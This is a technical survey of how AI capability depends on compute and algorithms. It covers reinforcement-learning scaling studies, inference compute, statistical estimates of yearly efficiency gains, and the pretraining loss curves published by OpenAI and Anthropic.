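Llama 4 Scout's higher ceiling suggests that the return on RL depends on the pretrained model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this dependence in chess, where they could afford to vary both stages. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Most runs were too short to show a ceiling, so they fitted a straight line in the logarithm of RL compute:

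R = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

Lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after reinforcement learning (RL), with a rank correlation of 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10^20. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster as RL compute increased. Pretraining loss does not measure what RL adds, but it predicts how well a model will do after a given amount of RL.

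The best share of compute to spend on RL grew with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter model. A model needs enough pretraining to gain much from RL, but further pretraining brings diminishing returns. Shen and colleagues also found that the gains from RL depended on pretraining in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, although they didn't repeat the full search for the best split of compute.

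Developers must also decide how to divide the RL budget itself. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied the number of problems per batch, attempts per problem and updates in experiments on three language models, using about 120,000 GPU-hours. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. In one set of runs, the best number stayed at 512, although they tested up to 2,048.

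Extra attempts matter most on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts will all fail 85% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. With 512 attempts, this happens only 0.6% of the time. Khatri and colleagues saw almost no difference between 8 and 32 attempts per problem, but that range is too narrow to contradict the later result.

It is less clear whether a ceiling always appears. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve and a straight line to scores from the first 200 steps of RL on a 14-billion-parameter model. The two were nearly indistinguishable over that range, so they trained for another 150 steps, almost doubling the compute. The scores stayed closer to the straight line when the model trained only on mathematics problems, but levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted when the training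 set also included programming problems. Both curves predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, doubt that every RL task has a scaling law. They trained small game-playing agents at Google DeepMind and found that average game scores were too uneven to extrapolate. Elo ratings, which rank agents by how often one outscores another, rose by 224 to 241 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and this trend held for budgets up to 100 times larger. But in one of the two games, the best model size shrank over part of the compute range before growing again, so researchers extrapolating from small experiments in that part would have wrongly predicted that it would keep shrinking.

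These studies also bear on whether RL teaches new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. In most of Cheng and Huang's mathematics tests, RL raised the success rate of a single attempt but lowered the share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a puzzle the original model rarely solved, RL raised the single-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. In chess, some correct moves that the model had given a probability below 5% became likely after RL, but on hard puzzles RL also made wrong moves more likely. The model has to succeed occasionally before RL can reward it, which helps explain why better pretraining makes RL more productive.

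### Compute per answer

Researchers were already expressing the value of post-training methods in pretraining compute before reasoning models existed. Davidson and colleagues compared each method's gain with its added costs:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9x on many tests | None | 10x |
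| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26x on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200x |
| InstructGPT, trained on human instructions and preferences | Over 3,900x at following instructions; none on many tests | 0.31% | 1x |

Many of these gains are lower bounds, because they come from comparisons with a larger model that still scored worse without the method. Like Toolformer's gains, they also hold only for particular tasks.

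In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the same measure to the first reasoning models. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's ordinary GPT models. They used it to estimate how much compute such a model would need to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The gain was about 9x on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Estimates for other tests and for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

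Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection. They were hardly better at writing fiction or guessing where someone took a photograph. Ho and Berg suspect that such tasks are harder to check or depend more on understanding images. Benchmarks mostly consist of questions with checkable answers, so the typical gain may be smaller on everyday work than on benchmarks. The 10x figure is also rough because it relies on few models and on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from.

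The gain also requires more computation each time the model answers a question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and switching on its extended reasoning multiplied that by another 10 to 20, so an answer could take 20 to 60 times as many tokens in total. Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to training and half to the extended reasoning. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) compares the models at equal numbers of tokens, which removes the newer model's advantage from writing more, and so gives training a smaller share.

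Ord also used charts that OpenAI published with o1 to compare the gains from RL compute and from compute per answer. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100x more compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from 33% to 66%, about half as many points. At those rates, 10x more RL compute improves the score about as much as 3x more compute per answer, and it would take 10,000x more RL compute to match 100x more compute per answer.

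Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL's gains come largely from longer answers, but objects that Ord's slopes are based on a few data points for early recipes. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's. That difference alone would close the gap Ord found, although the runs were much smaller than OpenAI's.

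Methods also improve on the third axis. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score and cost roughly a third as much, despite its higher price per token. Meta gets shorter answers by penalising long reasoning during RL. On some tests, Muse Spark first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and finally lengthened its reasoning again to improve further.

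### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's move from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 shows a developer shifting spending from one scaling curve to another. GPT-4.5 used about 10x more pretraining compute than GPT-4. Tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate the expected improvement, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted. But GPT-4.5 was expensive to run. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists prices per token 10 to 15 times those of GPT-4o. In the newsletter Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

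Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, although the old trend of about 100x more per generation would have required around 10^27 FLOP. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training gives equal performance after $20 million of pretraining, so the total cost falls about ninefold.

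The return on the next dollar best explains the choice to put additional compute into post-training. Epoch AI judges that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In the illustration, the first costs an extra $4 million and the second an extra $400 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked enough time, experimental compute and good training problems, and faced strong competition from Anthropic in coding. Experiments on a large model are slower and more expensive because each attempt takes more compute to generate. The compute saving applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall.

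This advantage could not last long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training 10x every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute in eight months, so Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to need a larger total compute budget again.

### A better method or a new place to spend

OpenAI's o1 clearly counts as software progress under Epoch AI's definition, because it needed less training compute for the same capability. Before researchers found recipes that worked, no developer could have achieved the same gain by putting more compute into post-training. In the discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one participant compares reasoning training with the transformer, which everyone counts as algorithmic progress even though later models are more likely to use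 it. The participant also sees a possible difference, since reasoning models may be using less training compute in exchange for more compute per answer.

The case for counting this progress as scale is that most of the later gains required more compute. OpenAI used over ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. Khatri and colleagues' curves show that scores rise with RL compute even when the recipe stays the same. If a user then pays for 30 times as many tokens per answer, it is misleading to describe the result as the same capability for less compute.

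Counting only total training compute confuses scale with algorithmic improvement. Suppose a developer raises RL compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute without changing the recipe. RL compute grows tenfold, but total training compute grows by only 9%, so an analyst would attribute nearly all of the improvement to better algorithms. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and the analyst would attribute much more of the improvement to scale. Measured algorithmic progress would therefore slow down even if researchers kept improving algorithms at the same rate.

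It is more accurate to treat the discovery of a workable recipe as an advance in method, further compute used on it as scale, and changes such as CISPO as improvements to the new curve. Even then, the discovery has no single compute-equivalent gain, because the gain is zero for a developer who does no RL and grows with the amount of RL compute and the length of the answers. Ho and Berg estimate that switching off extended reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet removes about half of the gain. Ord estimates that holding its token count equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's would remove most of it.

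## Statistical estimates from released models

Controlled experiments can isolate a change of method, but almost all of them involve models far smaller than the ones people use. Released models provide evidence at full scale. Each has a date, some measure of performance and often a known or estimated amount of training compute, so researchers can estimate how much less compute is needed each year to reach a given performance. Their central estimates range from under 3x a year to about 60x.

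### Two ways to measure the trend

The simplest approach is to fix a level of performance and track the least compute that has reached it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image classifiers by retraining later open-source designs to see how much compute each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times less than AlexNet, an improvement of about 1.7x a year. In translation, they found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, an improvement of 3.9x a year.

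This approach needs no theory of how performance depends on compute, but it uses only the few models that set a new efficiency record at the chosen level. The alternative is to fit a scaling law with a time term to every model in a dataset. Any improvement associated with a model's date, rather than its size or data, then counts as software progress. In *Algorithmic progress* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu fitted such a law to over a hundred image classifiers. They found that better algorithms were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, or 2.5x a year, well above Hernandez and Brown's rate for the same kind of task.

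### Adding time to a scaling law

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did the same for language models. They collected over 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, and had enough information to use 231 of them. The models date from 2012 to 2023 and span eight orders of magnitude in training compute. They measured performance as the loss on Wikipedia articles or newspaper text.

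They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and let parameters and data become more productive each year:

L = E + A/(N·e^(mt))^p + B/(D·e^(nt))^q

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and m and n are the growth rates of "effective" parameters and "effective" data. If m were 0.1, a model of a given size would perform like a model from a year earlier with 10.5% more parameters. Since compute is 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate m + n, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(m + n) years.

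The main fit gives m = 0.06 and n = 0.90, so compute needs halve about every 8.7 months. Refitting to resampled data gives a median of 8.4 months, which means compute needs fall by 2.7x a year, a figure people usually round to 3x. Taken literally, the fitted values of m and n imply that nearly all of the progress came from using data better. But m and n are poorly determined separately, and Epoch AI reports that small changes to the fitting procedure can reverse the split. The sum of m and n is more stable. The method also can't distinguish better data from algorithms that learn more from the same data.

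The original 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8x to 6.3x a year. Epoch AI has since recalculated it with updated data as 1.5x to 64x a year, with the same central estimate. At 1.5x a year, efficiency would grow only 38-fold in nine years.

The well-known total of 22,000x comes from extending the central trend from 2014 to 2023. Later papers often give the period as 2012–2023, which lowers the implied rate from 3.0x to 2.5x a year. Ho and colleagues warn that no comparison in their dataset shows a gain as large as 10,000x. The 3,360x total from Gundlach and colleagues' experimental reconstruction falls well within the revised interval.

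Ho and colleagues also tried the simpler approach on their data. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, compared with every 6.9 months for Gopher and every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019. The halving time therefore varies by a factor of 2.5 depending on the target model.

Their formula assumes that each year's progress has the same proportional effect at every scale. They also tested versions in which the exponents p and q change over time, and these predicted held-out models almost as well, so the data can't show whether better methods shifted the curve or made it steeper. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this assumption, under which the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM counts as new progress each year. Byrnes guesses that all other improvements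 to the learning algorithm since 2018 amount to less than 10x, or about 30% a year, not counting better data or longer contexts.

The tests also changed over the period. A year of progress lowers perplexity, which is e^L, by about 10%. In one replication of a GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data lowered perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59. That reduction equals nearly four years of average progress, but much of it presumably came from training on the kind of text used in the test. Ho and colleagues expect such inconsistencies to add noise more than bias. They also didn't control for context length, and they estimate that longer contexts reduced loss each year by 10–60% as much as all algorithmic progress did.

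### Dividing the credit

Shapley values, a tool from game theory, divide the credit between interacting improvements by averaging each one's contribution over every order in which they could be added. Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100. More compute alone would lower it to 60, better methods alone to 80, and both together to 50. If compute is added first, it contributes 40 points and methods contribute 10. If methods are added first, they contribute 20 and compute contributes 30. On average, compute contributes 35 of the 50 points, or 70%, and methods contribute 15, or 30%.

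Ho and colleagues applied this to pairs of models, with four factors instead of two. Adding parameters and data together as scale, and the two kinds of efficiency as algorithms, gives:

| Comparison | Scale | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

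Across all of Ho and colleagues' comparisons, scale accounts for roughly 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%. The share for algorithms is low in the later comparisons because developers started to increase compute much faster around 2018. Ho and colleagues found no drop in the rate of algorithmic progress after that year.

These are shares of the fall in perplexity, and the shares of growth in effective compute are different. Between 2014 and 2023, training compute grew about a millionfold while algorithms contributed 22,000x, so compute accounts for 58% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Averaging over orders removes the arbitrary choice of which factor comes first, but it can't correct an error in the fitted law. The wide uncertainty about the yearly rate also carries over to both sets of shares.

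Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's share by fitting a fixed percentage by which its loss is lower than that of other architectures. The best fit is 4.6%, which they convert to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2x, with a 95% interval of 3.3x to 46x. Such a small reduction in loss equals a large gain in compute because the fitted slope is only about 0.025. The transformer would account for about 20% of the 22,000x on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress. The 7.2x estimate is far below the gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from their experiments, partly because a fixed percentage can barely capture an advantage that grows with scale.

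### Better methods and bigger budgets

A more basic weakness of the time term is that it assumes every developer in a given year has equally good methods, which is clearly false. If developers with better methods also tend to use more compute, or less, a statistical fit will attribute some of the effect of one to the other. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that the resulting estimate of algorithmic progress can be too high or too low.

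Suppose ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a test score, and better methods add 5 points each year at any given budget. The true rate of software progress is then 10^(5/10), or 3.2x a year. Suppose also that the richest developer has ten times its rival's compute and methods that are twice as efficient. Its model scores 13 points higher, and an analyst who accounts only for compute will attribute all 13 points to the tenfold increase. The analyst will then estimate software progress at 10^(5/13), or 2.4x a year. If the richest developer's methods are instead half as efficient as its rival's, its model leads by only 7 points, and the estimate rises to 5.2x.

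Larger datasets could plausibly go with either better or worse methods. Companies with large datasets may also have the best engineers. But a company with better methods may be able to release a leading model without spending as much, while a rival makes up for weaker methods with a bigger training run. Whitfill simulated the effect on the estimate using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' study, with the true improvement in data efficiency set at 45% a year. The estimate fell to 16.5% when dataset size and quality of method had a correlation of 0.5, and rose to 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much developers' methods differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

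The published rate appears too high. Experiments that hold the method fixed give a data exponent q of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.040. The growth rate n is the yearly decline in the data term divided by q, so a value of q that is nine times too small inflates n by the same factor. Using 0.37 instead would reduce the estimated growth in data efficiency from 2.5x a year to 1.1x.

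Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and it probably overstates the error, because Ho and colleagues' main fit has no floor. Leaving out the floor makes the exponent look smaller, but it shrinks the yearly decline in the same proportion, so the ratio of the two is unaffected. At a loss of 3.0 with a true floor of 1.7, an exponent of 0.37 would look like 0.16 at most, which is still four times 0.040. Ho and colleagues checked a version with a floor, but the fitted floor for Wikipedia text was about zero, so the check doesn't show what a realistic floor would do.

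### Slopes from families of models

Developers often train a family of models of different sizes with the same recipe. Comparing models within a family shows how much additional compute helps when the method stays fixed, which avoids most of the problem Whitfill describes. Two later studies estimate their slopes from these comparisons.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model of capability c has an expected score on a benchmark of difficulty d of

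1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

where s measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model with c = d scores 50%. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the fit can place an easy benchmark from 2019 and a hard one from 2025 on the same scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method.

They then assumed that capability is k·ln C + b, where C is compute, k is how much capability rises per unit of ln C, and b is the quality of the method. k averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. Among the leading models, excluding those known to be distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

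The result depends heavily on k. Using k from the first Llama family gives 5x a year, Llama 2 gives 4x and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Including statistical error, the range is 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues distrust the slope for Llama 3.1 but found no good reason to exclude it. Tracking the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones raises the central estimate to 9x.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure capability by time horizon, which is how long humans take to do software tasks that an AI agent completes with 50% success. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is 3.3x a year. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, time horizon grows roughly as compute to the power 0.454. Compute alone would have had to grow by 3.3^(1/0.454), or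 about 14x a year, to produce the whole trend. It grew by about 4x a year, which leaves a factor of roughly 3.5x a year to be explained by better methods.

Here too, a small error in the slope changes the estimate a lot. An exponent of 0.35 would give over 7x a year, and 0.55 would give about 2x. The published interval corresponds to 2x to 37x. Whitfill and colleagues had only two families to work with, and they inferred many of the time horizons from ordinary benchmarks instead of measuring them.

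### How fast followers catch up

Scher, in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025), returned to the simpler approach with models from March 2023 to September 2025. Scher measured performance with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen levels on the index, Scher selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The median slope implied that reaching a given level took 16x less compute each year, and a weighted average gave 57x.

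The individual slopes run from 2x to 30,000x a year, and the steepest rests on six models released within seven months. Adding xAI's Grok 4 produces slopes above a billion. Epoch AI explains that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute, and that a fivefold gain in one month extrapolates to 5^12, or 244 million, in a year.

A reader objected that such slopes can't fall below 1x, because the record for least compute can only fall or stay the same. The reader also suspected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, were responsible for the result. When Scher reran the analysis without those models, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x.

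Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly anyone can reproduce an existing capability. Followers can distil the leading model and know in advance that the goal is achievable, so a catch-up rate of 16x a year does not mean that the leader's effective compute grows that fast at a constant budget. For the following year, Scher expected catch-up of about 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

### Comparing the estimates

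In February 2026, Anson Ho, lead author on two of these studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI, and his best guess was 10x a year.

| Source | Models | Measure of performance | Yearly fall in compute needed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 179 models, up to 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6x | 1x–50x |
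| Whitfill and colleagues | Models METR tested, 2019–2025 | Time horizon on software tasks | 3.5x | 2x–37x |
| Scher | Models released 2023–2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | 16x (median) or 57x (weighted) | 2x–200x (80%, around a forecast of 20x) |
| Anson Ho's judgement, for Epoch AI | All of the above | Capability in general | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |

The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining. The later ones include some gains from post-training, which is one reason to expect them to be higher. They also measure task performance, and experiments on training data suggest that better data improves it more than better model recipes do. Ho's judgement of 10x is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training. As a rough check, Ho compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model from 2025 that used about the same training compute. The newer model's much higher score on MMLU implies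 progress of 2–5x a year.

The agreement among the five rows on "several times a year" is weaker evidence than it appears, because the studies share Epoch AI's compute estimates and two of them take a slope from Llama 3.1. Companies also rarely publish how much compute they used for their best models, so the studies often omit those models or rely on guesses about their compute. Scher's main analysis, for example, omits OpenAI's o1, which probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute. If so, including o1 would make the line for that level start lower and fall more slowly.

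Leaving out the compute used for teacher models and synthetic text also inflates the estimates. Ho and colleagues removed the distilled models they knew of from their 2025 analysis, but developers don't always disclose distillation. Training aimed at benchmarks inflates measured progress too. Ho lowers the estimate only slightly to account for this, because models generalise to some extent beyond the tests.

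### Differences between developers

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, drop the assumption that every developer is equally good. They studied 809 models without reasoning training, released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79·log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + model effect

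Here y is the score after a correction for guessing. Raising 10 to the power of an effect divided by 0.79 converts that effect to a factor of compute. The period effect for the last nine months is 0.69 higher than for the first year, so progress shared by all developers was equivalent to a 7.5x increase in compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5x a year. This estimate is not robust, because the whole gain had already appeared by the middle period, and among the ten major developers alone the gain is 2.2x and not statistically significant.

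Developers differ by much more than this. DeepSeek's models were 2.3 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers, and Microsoft's were 60 times as efficient. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and teacher models as part of a developer's advantage, so these factors may partly reflect compute that someone else used.

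They conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, while technique matters much more for small models. Two of their comparisons show the contrast. The first is between the best model in their earliest period and the best in their last. The second is between two models that score about the same, the later of which used 50 times less compute. The figures are changes in ln(y/(1 − y)):

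| Source of change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Frontier models' scores rose from 30% to 85% as compute grew 5,000-fold, and the growth in compute alone more than accounts for the gain. For the small models, shared progress and the developer's own techniques made up for the cut in compute. But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by shrinking a larger model, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

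One of the two doubtful inputs to the frontier result is GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026. If GPT-4.5 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and their coefficients stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.2, and GPT-4.5 would look only half as inefficient. When they repeated their analysis without any estimates from that source, compute was still the largest factor.

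The choice of starting model matters more. Llama 2 70B was the best model in their data for the first period, but GPT-4, released in March 2023, was more capable. Starting from GPT-4, the increase in compute to GPT-4.5 is about 10 times rather than 5,000 times. With the same coefficients, that increase contributes 0.79 and shared progress contributes 0.69, so compute's share of their total falls to just over half.

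Mertens and colleagues also break down the variance in scores across all their models. Compute explains 32% of it, and shared progress only about 3%. The small share for progress doesn't mean that progress is slow, because the share depends on how much compute varies and how long a period the data covers. If all the models had been released on the same day, time would explain none of the variance, even if methods were improving 10x a year. In this dataset, models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, while the release dates span only two and a half years. A longer period would give time a larger share at the same rate of progress.

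The large differences between individual models can also inflate catch-up estimates like Scher's. As more models come out, the most efficient one will look better by luck alone. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and varies as much as it does among a single developer's models, the best of 50 models would typically need about one-eleventh as much compute as the best of two, even without any progress.

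### Falling prices

The price of using a model is easier to observe than the compute used to train it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the fall in the cost of a given performance at 13x a year, or about 47% a quarter, but this includes the effect of cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues made a narrower estimate in their 2025 paper *Price of Progress*. They looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition between sellers, and after dividing out the falling price of hardware they found that efficiency improved about 3x a year.

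That is close to the 2024 estimate from training losses and to Amodei's 4x. Byrnes warns against treating the three as confirmation of one another, because the price estimate concerns inference, not training. Byrnes thinks inference prices fall mainly because developers distil ever-better large models into small ones.

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, then spends another 10^24 FLOP to distil it into a model a twentieth of the size that scores the same. Each token now takes a twentieth of the computation, so the price could fall 20-fold, even though the total training compute used to reach that score has risen by 1%. Conversely, an optimiser that halves the compute needed to train a model of a given size doubles training efficiency but leaves the cost of each token unchanged.

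## What laboratories have disclosed about their own models

Most of the statistical studies relied on outside estimates of the leading models' compute, and nearly all the recent studies judged quality by benchmark scores. The laboratories know the training compute and pretraining loss of every model they build, but for several years they mostly kept both secret. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' pretraining losses, and Anthropic also gave an upper limit on the training compute of most of its recent models.

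### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. The losses measure how well each model predicts part of OpenAI's own codebase, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed, held-out snapshot. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the 2026 model GPT-6.2 Astra about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. All three losses are below the floor for web text because code is much easier to predict.

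For most of this period, the loss barely changed. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in the newsletter thezvi that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier. The main exception was GPT-4.5, which was much larger. The loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3, and an unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.732.

Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation, meaning AI systems that help with the research. He adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Because he groups research with compute, his explanation doesn't show how much OpenAI moved along its scaling curve and how much it shifted the curve. Separating the two would require each model's training compute, but Pachocki published only the losses.

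The losses don't even reveal the total growth in effective compute, because nobody knows the floor for this code. Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of the measure. The table converts the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 into compute for several possible floors, using Hoffmann and colleagues' slope of 0.154 in place of the unknown slope for OpenAI's code:

| Assumed floor | Share of removable loss eliminated | Equivalent increase in compute |
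|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 3x |
| 0.3 | 25% | 6x |
| 0.5 | 37% | 19x |
| 0.6 | 48% | 73x |

The highest answer is more than 20 times the lowest, and a different slope would change all of them. A 0.01 fall in loss also corresponds to more compute as the loss approaches the floor, so progress wouldn't necessarily be slowing if the curve flattened.

Mowshowitz reports a concern that the curve may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by about 5% even when the model predicts the code equally well, so a real fall from 0.91 to 0.86 would look like no progress. The flat part of the curve could therefore be misleading, but the tokeniser changed too early to explain the fall in 2026. Toby Ord is also concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts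 this, but notes that OpenAI has only a small amount of held-out code to test on.

Microsoft has shown that laboratories can make their losses comparable. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokeniser, so their losses can be compared directly. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests that laboratories with different tokenisers could report bits per byte, which measures loss per byte of text instead of per token. They would still need a shared test set.

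### Models with equal losses and unequal scores

Pachocki published the curve to support a proposal that laboratories agree on limits tied to loss. Anthropic's reply came on December 4 from Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, published Anthropic's losses and compared both companies' losses with a capability score. The score is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the values:

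| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of Claude's and GPT's loss curves are comparable. Claude's lower losses therefore don't mean that it predicts text better than GPT. The scores also favour Claude slightly, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in publicly available ones. Comparing models from the same company avoids most of these problems.

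GPT-4o and o1 predict code equally well before post-training, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher on this index. Post-training and the longer answers it makes useful must account for nearly all of the difference. OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 a much larger pretraining run and no reasoning training, and it scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Reasoning training therefore raised the score more than OpenAI's largest increase in pretraining up to that time. This fits Ho and Berg's estimate that reasoning training was equivalent to roughly 10x more pretraining compute, although their estimate draws on much the same models.

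The Claude models show the same pattern in smaller steps. The score rose by 2.9 points from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.6 and by 7.6 points from 3.6 to 3.7, which introduced extended reasoning. Loss alone would have shown no progress at Anthropic between June 2024 and February 2025.

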